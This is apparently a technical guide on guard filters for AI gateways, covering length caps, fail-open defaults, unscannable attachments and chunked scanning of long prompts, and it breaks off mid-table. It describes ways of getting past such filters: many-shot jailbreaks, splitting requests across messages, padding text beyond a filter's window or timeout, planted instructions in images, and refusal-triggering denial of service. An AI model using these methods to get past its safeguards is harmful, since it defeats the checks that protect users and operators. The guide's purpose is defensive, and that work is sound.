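A cap is useful even when the filter can read everything, because it sets a maximum cost for each request. It can't limit the total cost by itself. The $80 in the example is for 100,000 requests, and an attacker who sends a million short ones would exceed it, so AWS recommends rate limits alongside character and token limits on prompts.

A cap also rules out attacks that only work at lengths above it. Salesforce's *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt* notes that length limits make some role-play jailbreaks less effective. The best-known case involves much longer prompts. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) described filling a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. A handful of these had little effect on a safety-trained model, but a very large number made it likely to comply with a real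 request at the end. The full paper, *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024), reported that effectiveness rose with the number of examples, following a power law, up to hundreds of them.

The attack had become practical because context windows had grown from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models. Anthropic wrote that shortening the window would be the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but it wanted a solution that let users keep the benefits of long inputs. Training the model to refuse such prompts only increased the number of examples the attack needed. Classifying and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61 per cent to 2 per cent.

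Developers have kept long context windows since then, and researchers have continued to find weaknesses involving very long prompts. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and concluded that length was the main factor in whether such attacks worked. They also concluded that the examples didn't have to be carefully written or even harmful. This strengthens the case for a cap, because a filter that looks for harmful examples may find none.

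It is harder to say how much protection a particular cap gives. A power law has no threshold below which a prompt is safe, and Anthropic found that the attack needed a shorter prompt when combined with other techniques, and often when aimed at a larger model. In the illustrative service, the chat cap of 4,600 tokens would limit users to roughly the prompt lengths possible in early 2023. The 64,000-token cap for trusted accounts would allow prompts about 14 times as long. A cap does not stop short attacks, such as the one on Cline, which fitted into the title of a bug report.

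### Content spread over several messages or files

The main weakness of a per-message cap is that the model reads messages together. With a cap of 4,600 tokens per message, a user can still put 40,000 tokens in the model's context by sending ten messages of 4,000 tokens. If the filter checks each message separately, it never checks a request split across them as a whole, and each part may be harmless alone. A per-file cap has the same weakness when a user attaches several files or an agent opens them one after another.

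Counting the entire context on every call solves this within one conversation, because the filter then receives all the parts together and their combined length can't exceed its window. But in the illustrative chat service, a user who writes 300 tokens and receives 500 in each exchange would reach the 4,600-token cap during the sixth exchange. The operator then has to either end the conversation, or remove the oldest turns for both the filter and the model and tell the user that the assistant no longer has them. A cap that is generous for single messages can be very tight for conversations, so the length log needs to record the lengths of both.

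Even a cap on the full context can't catch a request split across separate conversations. A user can submit one part today and another tomorrow, and an assistant that keeps notes between sessions may later combine them. The gateway should count and check those notes like any other text when the assistant retrieves them, but until then each part passes on its own. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* lists handling unwanted series of inputs as a separate control, and recommends logging each request's user, time, input and output so that an operator can find suspicious patterns across requests.

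## Refusing what the filter cannot fully inspect

A request can be under the length cap and still contain something the filter can't read, such as a damaged attachment or a link to a file stored elsewhere. A rule that the main model receives only text the guard filter has inspected covers these cases as well as overlong text. Under this rule, the gateway forwards a request only after the filter has finished checking every part of it, not merely because the filter has raised no alarm.

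The filter also has to finish before the main model starts. Some guard pipelines save time by running the two in parallel. The open-source gateway LiteLLM has a mode that does this, and OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a guide to the company's Guardrails library, describes an input stage that works the same way. By the time the filter finishes, the model already has the text and may have started using any tools that its provider runs.

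### Clean, flagged and not fully scanned

A check can end in three ways. The text is clean if the filter inspected all of it and found nothing, and flagged if the filter found something, even in a partial scan. If the filter found nothing but didn't inspect everything, the text is not fully scanned. Many programs have room for only two of these results:

```
function is_harmful(text):
    try:
        return filter.detects(text)      # true or false
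    on error:
        return false

if not is_harmful(text): send_to_model(text)
```

If the filter times out or rejects the text as too long, this function returns `false`, so the rest of the program has no way to distinguish an unchecked text from a clean one. By default, OpenAI's library also returns `tripwire_triggered=False` when a guardrail fails to run, and the request continues. An operator who wants an error instead has to set `raise_guardrail_errors=True`.

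Returning `true` on an error would keep unread text away from the model, but it would also report a harmless long document as an attack. Virus scanners have had similar problems, both letting unread content through and flagging harmless files. According to openSUSE's documentation, the scanner ClamAV stops scanning at the size limit and marks the file "OK". An optional setting makes it report "FOUND" instead, though the documentation notes that this does not imply infection. GOV.UK, the British government's website, uses ClamAV on uploads. Its developer page *asset-manager* explains that a file over the limits can trigger an error called `InfectedFile`, and that the likely remedy is to raise the limits.

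A third value avoids both mistakes:

```
function verdict(text):
    try:
        result = filter.scan(text)
    on error:
        return NOT_FULLY_SCANNED
    if result.found_something:           return FLAGGED
    if result.inspected_all_of(text):    return CLEAN
    return NOT_FULLY_SCANNED

if verdict(text) == CLEAN: send_to_model(text)
```

The last line forwards text on only one value, so a new or renamed status from the supplier causes a refusal, not a bypass. With Model Armor, `CLEAN` should require both `NO_MATCH_FOUND` and confirmation that every relevant filter ran successfully. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* treats an overall result of `PARTIAL` or `FAILURE` as indeterminate, along with any filter that was skipped or returned an error. If a filter truncates silently, the gateway has to work out `inspected_all_of` itself by counting tokens. A request with several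 parts, such as files or chunks of a long text, counts as flagged if any part is flagged. If no part is flagged but the filter couldn't finish one of them, the whole request counts as not fully scanned.

Some scanners also report why they couldn't scan a file. AWS's *Monitoring S3 object scans in Malware Protection for S3* lists separate results for unsupported files, files the scanner had no permission to open, and scans that failed. Knowing the reason helps users tell whether they can fix the problem themselves, as they can when a document is too long but not when a connection is broken. The scanner can also attach its result to the file as a tag, which AWS suggests using to block access until the scan is complete.

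A missing result should be treated like an incomplete one. Promptfoo also notes that Google's Vertex AI platform can continue without Model Armor when it is unavailable, so an ordinary answer from the model doesn't prove that any screening took place.

### How LiteLLM handles attachments it cannot scan

LiteLLM can send requests to Model Armor before they reach the main model, and since version 1.92.0 it has sent attached documents as well as message text. According to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*, LiteLLM blocks a request by default if it can't get an attached document scanned. Two settings relax this rule. The last column of the table assumes that `fail_on_error` keeps its default value of `true`.

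| Attachment | Default | `fail_on_error: false` | `skip_unscannable_attachments: true` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link or file identifier only | Blocked | Passes unscanned | Passes unscanned |
| Document over 4 MB | Blocked | Passes unscanned | Blocked |
| Data that won't decode | Blocked | Passes unscanned | Blocked |
| Model Armor returns an error | Blocked | Passes unscanned | Blocked |
| Image | Passes unscanned | Passes unscanned | Passes unscanned |
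| Document in which Model Armor finds a match | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The narrower setting exists because many developers store files elsewhere and send only a reference, as Vertex AI recommends. LiteLLM never receives the files' contents, so by default it would block all of these requests. Setting `fail_on_error` to `false` would let them through, but it would also let through requests in the other three cases. An operator who only wanted file links to work could then forward every document unscanned during a Model Armor outage.

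Even the narrower setting breaks the forwarding rule, because the model may read the file behind the link. The setting is safe only if something else has scanned that file, and an operator shouldn't assume that this happened at upload. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* states that its gateway, AISIX, runs no guardrail on files uploaded through its file-storage routes, and that the usage log doesn't show that they went unscanned. A later chat request might contain only the file's identifier.

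The main weakness in LiteLLM's default is its handling of images. If the purchasing manager's supplier sent page 30 as an image, LiteLLM would pass the planted instruction to any model that can read images. To follow the rule, the operator has to either block images at the gateway or extract their text, run it through the filter, and send the model the text instead of the image.

The 4 MB limit also allows files far longer than Model Armor's attack filter can read. A plain-text file of that size holds about a million tokens, while the filter reads 65,536. LiteLLM treats a tool result too large for Model Armor to scan fully as an error, but its documentation gives no such rule for messages or uploaded documents. An operator can test how LiteLLM handles an oversized document by uploading a harmless 1 MB text file, which has about 250,000 tokens. If LiteLLM forwards it, the 4 MB limit doesn't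 stop files that the attack filter can't fully read.

LiteLLM returns status code 400 both for harmful content and for an attachment it couldn't scan. Only the accompanying text distinguishes the two, for example by giving the file's size and the limit. An application that shows its users only "request blocked" hides this difference from them. API7's gateway makes the two cases harder to confuse by returning a separate error code, `guardrail_unavailable`, for content it couldn't evaluate.

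### Alternatives to refusing the whole request

Dropping the unscanned part and saying so suits a request with several attachments, since the assistant can work on nine files and report that it didn't read the tenth. But the main model may not take the omission into account.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested how models respond when a search tool reports that it found no reliable results. They removed the articles that answered 557 questions from a searchable copy of Wikipedia and had the tool return a short notice instead of irrelevant passages. For two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, the notice raised the average share of questions on which the model said it didn't know from 24 to 84 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the share rose only from 1.4 to 3.2 per cent, because these models mostly answered from memory. An instruction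 in the system prompt worked better for them, but the share still reached only 17 per cent.

The wording also affected how often Haiku declined to answer. On one of the two question sets, it declined 16 per cent of the time with the ordinary tool, 34 per cent with an explanatory notice, and 70 per cent when the notice also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". A low-confidence warning placed above the usual passages had almost no effect, at 18 per cent. This suggests that attaching a caution to unchecked text may do little, although the experiment tested irrelevant search results, not attacks.

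A model can't recall a private contract from memory as it can a fact from Wikipedia, but it could still write a confident summary of whatever remained. The gateway should therefore add a notice to the answer naming the missing file, rather than rely on the model to mention it.

A system can give the model only the portion of a request that the filter inspected. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this "view alignment" in *Prompt Overflow*, which studies attacks that exploit the difference between what a filter and a model can process. They consider it a strong guarantee with a significant drawback, because it shrinks the model's usable context window to whatever the filter can handle. With a single call to Llama Prompt Guard 2, a model with a million-token context window would be limited to 510 tokens.

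The portion can come from anywhere in the document. For the manager's question about liability, the gateway could search the contract for passages on liability, indemnity and insurance, and send those passages to both the filter and the model. They would be far more useful than the first few pages. Searching works less well for a question such as "is anything unusual in this contract?", because nobody knows in advance which passages matter.

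**A service can hold the request for human review.** A person can recognise an ordinary annual report that happens to be too long, and can approve it without weakening the rule for everyone else. But review takes a lot of staff time when many requests are held. The illustrative service in the previous section refused 2,000 requests a day under its single cap. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time reviewers. Five minutes also isn't long enough to read a 40-page contract. Reviewers would need to see the extracted text as well, since white type on a white page is invisible in the original file. Review makes most sense where requests are few and mistakes have serious consequences.

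The gateway can let the assistant answer with **tools and data access switched off**. If the assistant can't send email, change files or open other records, a planted instruction can do much less damage, and the user still gets an answer based on the whole document. But this option gives up the forwarding rule and only limits what the assistant can do afterwards. It doesn't stop a jailbreak, where the harm is in the answer itself, and it wouldn't have helped the purchasing manager, who would still have received a false summary. The tools and data access must also stay off as long as the unscanned text is in the conversation, because the model could follow the planted instruction if the gateway turns them back on for the next message.

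A less drastic option is to review actions instead of documents. The *Action Firewall*, part of a small open-source project, allows an action, denies it or queues it for human approval. An assistant that summarises a hundred long files may attempt only one or two risky actions, so this queue can be much shorter than a queue of documents.

### Denial of service through refusal

The main objection to refusal is that it gives outsiders a way to stop the assistant from working. Suppose a buyer asks an assistant to compare ten bids in a shared folder, and one bidder has uploaded a 5 MB file. If the gateway refuses the whole request, that bidder has blocked the comparison, even if the file contains no malicious text.

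Researchers have studied attacks that deliberately trigger refusals since at least 2024. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers could use a safety filter's false alarms to block legitimate users. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) described "blocker" documents, which an attacker adds to a database so that an assistant searching it refuses to answer a particular question. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, made such documents work across nine models, including GPT-5.2, without access to the systems they were attacking. Their documents make the question look risky to answer and contain no instructions that a filter could catch. Triggering a refusal with an oversized file takes much less skill than any of these attacks.

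This has also happened outside the laboratory. Anthropic had published a test string that made Claude stop responding, so that developers could check how their programs handled a refusal. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), an account written by an AI agent, describes how someone put the string on a Wikipedia talk page that the agent fetched on a schedule. Each fetch ended the session without an error message, and finding the cause took twelve hours. Anthropic removed the string's effect in May 2026, according to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*.

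Letting unscanned text through is a poor solution, because anyone who can make the check fail can then get past it. *From Shield to Target* (2026) showed this with documents that took a filter far longer than usual to scan. A single document could slow down a filter that several agents shared, and if the filter failed open under the load, text got through unscanned.

#### Refusing the item and not the task

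A better reply withholds only the item that the filter couldn't inspect. Several products do this for tool results. When a check on a tool result fails, LiteLLM by default gives the model a tool failure instead. API7's gateway returns a blocked tool result as an ordinary tool error, so the agent can try something else. OpenAI's library rejects a tool output that breaks its rules but lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. For uploaded documents, however, LiteLLM blocks the entire request if one attachment can't be scanned.

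This reply works well in the example of the ten bids. The buyer gets a comparison of nine bids and a note about the tenth, and the tenth bidder has harmed only itself. The reply works badly when the task is entirely about the missing item, as with the 40-page contract. It can also help an attacker who wants a document ignored. If someone pads an unfavourable inspection report until it exceeds the limit, the assistant will summarise only the favourable ones, and a reader who skips the note will get the wrong impression.

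In malware scanning, the refused item is often the dangerous one. ESET, a security company, found a malicious script containing a comment that asked for help building a nuclear weapon. The attackers apparently hoped an AI code scanner would refuse to read further. Another group filled a file with tens of thousands of copies of one phrase to exhaust the scanner's context window. ESET says a lack of output from the scanner must trigger further checks. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), on a similar case, notes that conventional methods such as pattern matching still work on these files. A security review can therefore pass a refused file to another scanner, but it should never count the file as safe.

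The application also has to remove the refused item from the conversation history. Many applications resend the whole history with every message, so a refused file left in it will cause a refusal each time. Frichette described the same effect with the test string, which kept stopping Claude until somebody removed it from the stored conversation. OpenAI recommends adding a message to the history only after it has passed the checks.

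API7 also offers a setting that checks only the latest turn, but AISIX still forwards the earlier messages. The client program supplies those messages, so it could insert text that the filter has never inspected. A gateway can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of each message that passes the filter and skipping only messages that exactly match one already stored.

#### Limits for each source

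A separate allowance for each source stops any one source from using up all the space. If the filter can inspect 64,000 tokens and there are ten bidders, the gateway can reserve 6,400 tokens for each bid. A bidder who uploads far more than that excludes only its own bid. The gateway can also divide the filter's time by source, which would limit the damage from documents like those in *From Shield to Target*.

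Giving each source an equal allowance depends on knowing who the source is. Bidders in a formal tender have accounts and contracts, but anyone can register several email addresses or edit a public wiki page under different names. A single allowance for the whole wiki page doesn't help, because one person can fill it and shut out the other contributors. Equal allowances can also be too small for honest work. A 6,400-token allowance holds 10 to 16 pages at the rates used for the contract, and a serious bid may be longer.

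With both measures in place, an attacker can still keep the assistant from reading a document that the attacker controls or can enlarge. This does much less harm than stopping the whole task, and people can work around it if they know which item is missing and why. The delay in clawtom's case came largely from the lack of a message with that information.

### Operators who switch the check off

When refusals interrupt ordinary work, operators come under pressure to remove the check. An operator who gets complaints about failed uploads can stop the complaints in a minute by setting `fail_on_error` to `false`. Attacks then go unexamined, and probably nobody will complain about them.

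Suppliers sometimes recommend turning a protection off. Kong advises customers to disable Model Armor's "floor setting", a minimum level of screening for a whole project or organisation, when it conflicts with Kong's own Model Armor plugin. The plugin still checks traffic through Kong's gateway, but requests that reach Google's models by another route may lose their only check. Other exceptions are built into the product. According to NetApp's *Can the file support bypassing virus scan if the maximum file size*, its storage system releases files above the maximum scan size without scanning them, even when the operator has made scanning mandatory.

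These examples show how a check can disappear, but not how often operators remove one because of refusals. API7 went the other way in version 0.11.0 of its gateway, changing the default from letting unchecked requests through to blocking them. An operator who had never set the option may therefore see refusals for the first time after upgrading, even if the traffic hasn't changed.

The operator can reduce the pressure by recording the cause of each refusal and handling each common cause separately. If most refusals come from one team that sends file links, the operator can scan that team's storage and apply `skip_unscannable_attachments` to that team alone. If the cause is an outage, the operator needs a backup filter. Each exception should have an owner and an expiry date, because a temporary setting is easy to forget once the complaints stop.

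A gateway may still refuse some requests during a trial period without enforcement, like the one for a length cap. In API7's gateway, even a guardrail in monitoring mode refuses a request body it can't read, unless the operator has set it to fail open. Refusals for length are easier to avoid safely, because the gateway can extract a long document's text and send it to the filter in pieces.

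## Splitting a long request into chunks and scanning each one

Chunked scanning lets a filter with a small window check all of a long document that a length cap would reject. Time and cost rise with the length of the text, so the service still needs a cap, but the cap can be much higher than the filter's window.

### The procedure

The gateway needs two settings: W, the number of tokens in a chunk, and o, the number of tokens that neighbouring chunks share. It then takes these steps:

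1. Tokenise the whole text with the filter's own tokeniser, with truncation turned off.
2. Cut the tokens into chunks of W, starting each chunk W − o tokens after the start of the one before.
3. Send every chunk to the filter.
4. Block the request if the filter flags any chunk.
5. If the filter flags nothing but a chunk fails or times out, treat the whole request as not fully scanned.

The first chunk covers W tokens and each later one adds up to W − o new ones. A text of L tokens, where L is greater than W, therefore needs

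n = 1 + ⌈(L − W) / (W − o)⌉

chunks. The half-brackets mean rounding up, because a partly filled last chunk still needs a scan.

The security company 0DIN publishes its settings for SusFactor, a filter with a 512-token window. The *SusFactor* page in the any-guardrail library's documentation lists a chunk length W of 510 tokens, which leaves room for the two special tokens, and an overlap o of 50. Each chunk after the first therefore adds 460 new tokens. A text of 100,000 tokens makes 218 chunks, and one of a million makes 2,174. The 40-page contract would need 35 to 59 chunks. Silverstein, Golub and colleagues write in the research paper *SusFactor* that they did not design the filter to detect instructions hidden in documents, so it suits a user's padded jailbreak better than the contract.

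Two programming mistakes can leave part of the text unscanned. The first is rounding down in the formula, which drops the last chunk and misses up to 459 tokens at the end of the text, where an attacker would probably look first. The second is turning each chunk of tokens back into text before sending it to the filter. The filter tokenises that text again, and a word cut in half at the edge may take more tokens than before, so a chunk of exactly 510 tokens can become 512 and have its end truncated. The program should send the tokens themselves or count them again.

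A scan with more chunks is also more likely to be left incomplete by a failed call. If one call in 1,000 fails at random, about 20 per cent of 218-chunk scans will be incomplete. Retrying each failed call once would cut that to about 0.02 per cent, provided the failures are independent. During an outage, calls fail together, and the gateway has to apply its policy for unscanned text.

Two integrations of SusFactor have opposite defaults for such failures. The any-guardrail version rejects the text if the filter returns no scores. *Bring 0DIN Defense to LiteLLM in Five Minutes* (Golub and Silverstein, 2026) describes a plugin that lets requests through when the classifier fails, so that a broken filter doesn't cause an outage. Even when the classifier works, the plugin by default marks a suspicious request and lets it continue.

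### Choosing the chunk size and the overlap

The largest possible W is the filter's inspection window minus any special tokens. A smaller W may be better if the filter's recall falls as texts get longer. With WildGuard-7B, for example, 4,000-word chunks would require fewer calls but lose most of the protection that Chen and colleagues measured at 256 words. But halving W to 255 tokens while keeping a 50-token overlap raises the count for a 100,000-token text from 218 chunks to 488. The filter then has less context for each chunk and more chances to raise a false alarm.

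The overlap protects content that lies across a cut. Any passage no longer than o appears whole in at least one chunk. A longer passage may or may not, depending on where it starts. For a passage of m tokens in a long text, where m is greater than o but no greater than W, the share of starting positions at which no chunk contains all of it is

(m − o − 1) / (W − o)

The table applies this to a planted instruction of 150 tokens, about the length of a paragraph, with W at 510.

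| Overlap, in tokens | Chunks for 100,000 tokens | Extra text scanned | Positions at which a 150-token passage is split |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 197 | 0% | 29% |
| 50 | 218 | 11% | 22% |
| 150 | 278 | 42% | 0% |
| 255 | 392 | 100% | 0% |

The one-sentence instruction in the contract would fit within a 50-token overlap. To keep whole paragraphs together, an operator would need about 28 per cent more chunks than with SusFactor's settings. The filter can still catch a split passage if either half is enough to trigger it. But an attacker who knows the settings can deliberately place the passage on a cut, so 22 per cent isn't a reliable estimate of the chance of a split.

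F5's *Prompt Guard* describes a filter component that lets the operator set both the chunk size and the overlap. Chunks can be 32 to 512 tokens long, with a default of 512, and the default overlap is half a chunk. The default settings keep any passage of up to 256 tokens whole in at least one chunk, but roughly double the amount of text scanned. The overlap can be as large as one token less than the chunk. With 512-token chunks, that maximum overlap would split a 100,000-token text into 99,489 chunks, each starting one token after the last. F5 labels the component experimental and warns against using it in production.

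### Where to cut

Cutting at fixed positions is simple, and the operator can calculate the number of chunks in advance. But it splits sentences and words, so the filter receives fragments that may not resemble its training text.

The alternative is to cut at natural boundaries, such as the ends of paragraphs. TrueFoundry does this in its gateway for Microsoft's Prompt Shields. It looks first for a paragraph break, then a line break, then the end of a sentence, then the end of a word. If it finds none of these, it cuts at a fixed position. It needs this fallback because an attacker can submit a long string with no spaces or punctuation.

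The gateway also needs a minimum chunk size. If it cut at every paragraph break, a text made of one-word paragraphs would require one call per word. TrueFoundry cuts at a boundary only if the chunk is at least half full, so cutting at boundaries can at most roughly double the number of calls.

Chunks cut at natural boundaries still need to overlap, because an attacker can split an instruction across two paragraphs. TrueFoundry's chunks never overlap, so its filter could receive the two halves in separate calls. A gateway can cut at the end of a sentence and repeat the last few sentences at the start of the next chunk. The formula then only estimates the number of chunks, so the gateway has to count them before it decides whether the request is within the cap.

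### How existing products split text

Gateways that use commercial filters mostly measure length in characters, because the suppliers set their limits that way. The table compares five of these products and a change a developer proposed for one of them.

| Product | Largest chunk | Overlap | Where it cuts | How it handles the chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusFactor in any-guardrail | 510 tokens | 50 tokens | Fixed positions | Scores each one and keeps the highest score |
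| F5 | 512 tokens by default | Half a chunk by default | Fixed positions | Scans them in batches |
| TrueFoundry, for Azure | 9,500 characters | None | Natural boundaries where possible | Sends up to 10 at a time |
| LiteLLM, for Azure | 10,000 characters | None described | Between words | Stops once the filter flags one |
| LiteLLM, proposed for Bedrock | 25,000 characters | None described | Wherever the limit falls | Stops once the filter blocks one |
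| AISIX, for Azure | 10,000 characters | None described | Not described | Sends one at a time, with no maximum number |

LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* documents the splitting for Azure. The splitting for Bedrock comes from the code change proposed to LiteLLM in 2026, and LiteLLM's current documentation, *Bedrock Guardrails*, does not mention it. An operator who relies on the Bedrock splitting should test it by sending a harmless text of more than 25,000 characters and confirming that the gateway makes more than one call.

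Stopping at the first flagged chunk saves time and money on attacks, but not on clean documents, because every chunk of a clean document must be scanned. Most of a normal service's traffic is clean documents, so the operator should budget for complete scans.

TrueFoundry's gateway also stops sending new chunks after a detection, and the detection blocks the request even if another chunk returned an error. This matches the rule that a flagged part takes priority over an unscanned one. If some chunks fail and none is flagged, the result depends on the operator's enforcement strategy, and only a strategy that blocks on errors keeps the unscanned text from the model. The gateway retries up to twice when Azure is overloaded or temporarily unavailable, but not after a timeout.

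0DIN also offers SusFactor as a hosted service. 0DIN's *API* states that the service accepts prompts of any length, splits them and returns the highest score. 0DIN hasn't published the chunk size or overlap for this version, so an operator can't calculate which passages it might split. The hosted and local versions can give different results for the same long text.

### One long request can tie up the filter

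AISIX never truncates text, so it avoids the truncation bypass. But API7 documents no maximum number of chunks and no deadline for the whole scan. The 3,000-millisecond timeout in the example configuration applies to each call separately.

A full GPT-6.2 Astra input of 922,000 tokens holds about 3.7 million characters of English, or 369 chunks. The *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, in which the filter company GuardionAI's own product ranks first, gives a median of 169 milliseconds for a call to Azure Prompt Shields. At that speed, AISIX would take about a minute to scan the input. If every call took just under three seconds, the scan would last 18 minutes without triggering a timeout. The main model might reject an even longer text after the scan for exceeding the context window.

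AISIX sends one chunk at a time, so a single long request uses only a small part of Azure's capacity. Microsoft listed a limit of 1,000 calls per 10 seconds on a 2024 preview page for Prompt Shields. A sequential scan at 169 milliseconds a call makes about six calls a second, so 17 long requests at once would use the entire quota if that limit still applies. Scans of other users' short requests would then start to fail. AISIX would block those requests by default, or forward them unchecked if the operator had set it to fail open.

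A long request can more easily delay others when a self-hosted filter handles one chunk at a time. If the filter takes chunks in order of arrival, a ten-word question submitted just after a million-token document waits for all 2,174 of the document's chunks. The operator can prevent this by having the filter take one chunk from each waiting request in turn, so the short question waits for only a few chunks.

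Scanning chunks in parallel finishes each request sooner but uses up a shared quota faster. TrueFoundry's limit of 10 simultaneous chunks is meant to stop one request from using up Azure's rate limit. Ten simultaneous calls would come to about 59 calls a second, so two requests running at that rate would exceed Microsoft's 2024 figure for the limit. The operator therefore needs a limit for the whole service as well as one for each request.

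AWS News' *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) gives limits of 50 calls and 200 text units a second in the two regions with the highest text quota. A text unit is 1,000 characters, so an operator who sends chunks of that size reaches the call limit after only 50 text units. The operator needs chunks of at least 4,000 characters to use the whole text quota. Even then, a 400,000-character document uses up the account's quota for two seconds, or for 16 seconds in a region with a quota of 25 text units a second. AWS also warns that Amazon's newer checking service may reject a sudden burst of calls, such as one from a parallel scan, even if they stay below its per-minute limit.

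### How long a scan takes

Scanning time depends on how long the filter takes to scan a full chunk and how many chunks it can process at once. Scanning n chunks with k parallel workers takes n / k rounds, rounded up. The table uses published timings for 512 tokens and a 50-token overlap between chunks. The Llama Prompt Guard 2 timings come from hipocap and are for an A100 chip. Silverstein and colleagues measured SusFactor on an Apple laptop's processor.

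| Filter | One chunk | 100,000 tokens, one worker | 100,000 tokens, 16 workers | A million tokens, one worker | A million tokens, 16 workers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M | 19.3 ms | 4.2 s | 0.3 s | 42 s | 2.6 s |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | 92.4 ms | 20 s | 1.3 s | 3 min 21 s | 13 s |
| SusFactor | 322 ms | 70 s | 4.5 s | 11 min 40 s | 44 s |

The figures for 16 workers are correct only if the workers don't slow one another down. Several copies of a small filter can often share one large chip, but each will probably run somewhat slower than it would alone. F5, whose component scans chunks in batches, advises customers to measure the effect on their own hardware with realistic data. For SusFactor, 16 workers would require something like 16 laptops.

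Suppliers often quote timings for short prompts. 0DIN's *Performance* advertises less than about 50 milliseconds on recommended hardware and says the time varies with prompt length. Golub and Silverstein give a median of 15.6 milliseconds but no prompt length. On the laptop, SusFactor took 61 milliseconds for about 32 tokens and more than five times as long for a full window. The same article argues that the filter adds no noticeable delay because it runs alongside the main model and always finishes first. This is true for a short question, but scanning 218 full chunks could easily take longer than the model's answer.

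### Deriving a cap from a time budget

An operator can turn these timings into a length cap by deciding how long users should wait. If each chunk takes t milliseconds and the operator allows T milliseconds for the scan, each worker can complete T / t chunks, rounded down. The longest text that k workers can scan in time is then

L = W + (k × ⌊T / t⌋ − 1) × (W − o)

Suppose the service has 16 workers, a chunk takes 25 milliseconds to scan and the operator allows 500 milliseconds per request. Each worker can scan 20 chunks in that time, so the service can scan 320. At SusFactor's settings, the cap is 510 + 319 × 460, or 147,250 tokens. This is more than five times the longest estimate for the contract, but only about 16 per cent of a full GPT-6.2 Astra input. Scanning a million tokens in the same time would take 109 workers.

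For a small filter on suitable hardware, 25 milliseconds a chunk is realistic. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) measured 35 to 39 queries a second for two existing filters at a length of 512 tokens, or 26 to 29 milliseconds per query. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), a small classifier on an A100 took a median of 18.4 milliseconds per call, and 5 per cent of calls took longer than 27.6 milliseconds.

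The cap depends heavily on this number. With the same workers and the same half-second, the cap would be 184,050 tokens for Meta's smaller filter and 36,850 for its larger one. For SusFactor at its laptop speed, it would be only 7,410, because each worker would have time for just one chunk.

The calculation also assumes that all 16 workers are free. If two requests at the cap arrived together, scanning both would take a full second. An operator who expects several long requests at once can add workers, or calculate the cap as if each request gets only a share of them. With four workers per request, the cap falls to 80 chunks, or 36,850 tokens.

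The gateway should count the chunks before it sends any, so that it can refuse a request with too many immediately instead of starting a half-second scan it can't finish. It also needs a deadline for the whole scan, because a scan of 320 chunks will normally include about three calls that are among the slowest 1 per cent. When the deadline passes, the gateway should stop the remaining calls and treat the request as not fully scanned.

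By default, DataRobot's software allows text through if a guard takes longer than 10 seconds to scan it, according to the company's *Moderations guardrails*. An attacker could therefore get past a guard by adding enough filler to make the scan exceed that limit. The operator can change the setting so that a timeout blocks the text.

### What a scan costs

Azure bills by the text record. A partly filled record costs as much as a full one, so a text of 7,500 characters counts as eight records, according to Microsoft's *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane*. The rate depends on the customer's agreement and currency, so an operator should confirm it in Microsoft's pricing calculator. Turbo360 gives a rate of $0.38 per 1,000 records. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum gave the same figure in August 2025, in reply to Dziaugys's thread *Why are Content Safety input tokens so expensive?*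 (2025).

At that rate, a document of 400,000 characters, or about 100,000 tokens of English, makes 400 records and costs 15.2 cents to scan. Scanning a thousand such documents a day would cost $152. Processing the same document once with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about 80 cents, so the scan adds roughly a fifth to the input cost. Scanning it with the smaller Meta filter at Groq's price costs about a third of a cent, including a 50-token overlap.

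How the gateway splits the text affects the Azure bill slightly, since Azure rounds up each chunk separately. TrueFoundry's full chunks of 9,500 characters each count as ten records, for a total of 421 records, or 16 cents. Chunks of 10,000 characters with an overlap of 1,000 would come to 444 records, or 16.9 cents. Small chunks can waste much more, since a 600-character chunk costs as much as one of 1,000. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* (2024) therefore recommends batches close to whole multiples of 1,000 characters for Amazon's equivalent service.

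Repeated scans add more to the bill than rounding does. Sending the text to both Prompt Shields and Azure's text moderation doubles the charge to about 30 cents for the example. If the document stays in the conversation and the gateway scans the full context on every turn, ten turns cost more than $1.50 with Prompt Shields alone, unless the gateway can safely reuse earlier results.

A price limit, like a time limit, caps how long a scanned request can be. An operator willing to spend five cents on scanning a request can pay for 131 records, or about 33,000 tokens of English. If the time budget allows 147,250 tokens, the price limit is the lower cap, and the operator has to decide whether scanning longer documents is worth the extra cents.

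## What chunked scanning catches and what it misses

Every extra chunk adds time and expense, so an operator may prefer a filter that can inspect the whole request at once. Many newer guard filters are based on general language models and accept tens of thousands of tokens in one call. Such a filter prevents the truncation bypass, but most of those tested so far miss a harmful passage when enough harmless text surrounds it.

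### One harmful passage in a long text

Chen and colleagues took short texts labelled harmful or harmless from 17 public benchmarks and surrounded each with Wikipedia passages until the whole reached a set length, from 256 to 32,768 words. They discarded any passage that one of their screening filters flagged, so that the filler itself would not trigger the guardrails. The final set had 30,400 texts, 17,600 of which contained something harmful. They tested 13 guardrail models on it, two of them in both a strict and a lenient mode, for a total of 15 configurations.

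Recall fell by an average of 50 points, but the share of harmless texts that the filters correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points. The table shows recall for four of the configurations.

| Guard filter | 256 words | About 1,000 | About 4,000 | About 16,000 | About 32,000 |
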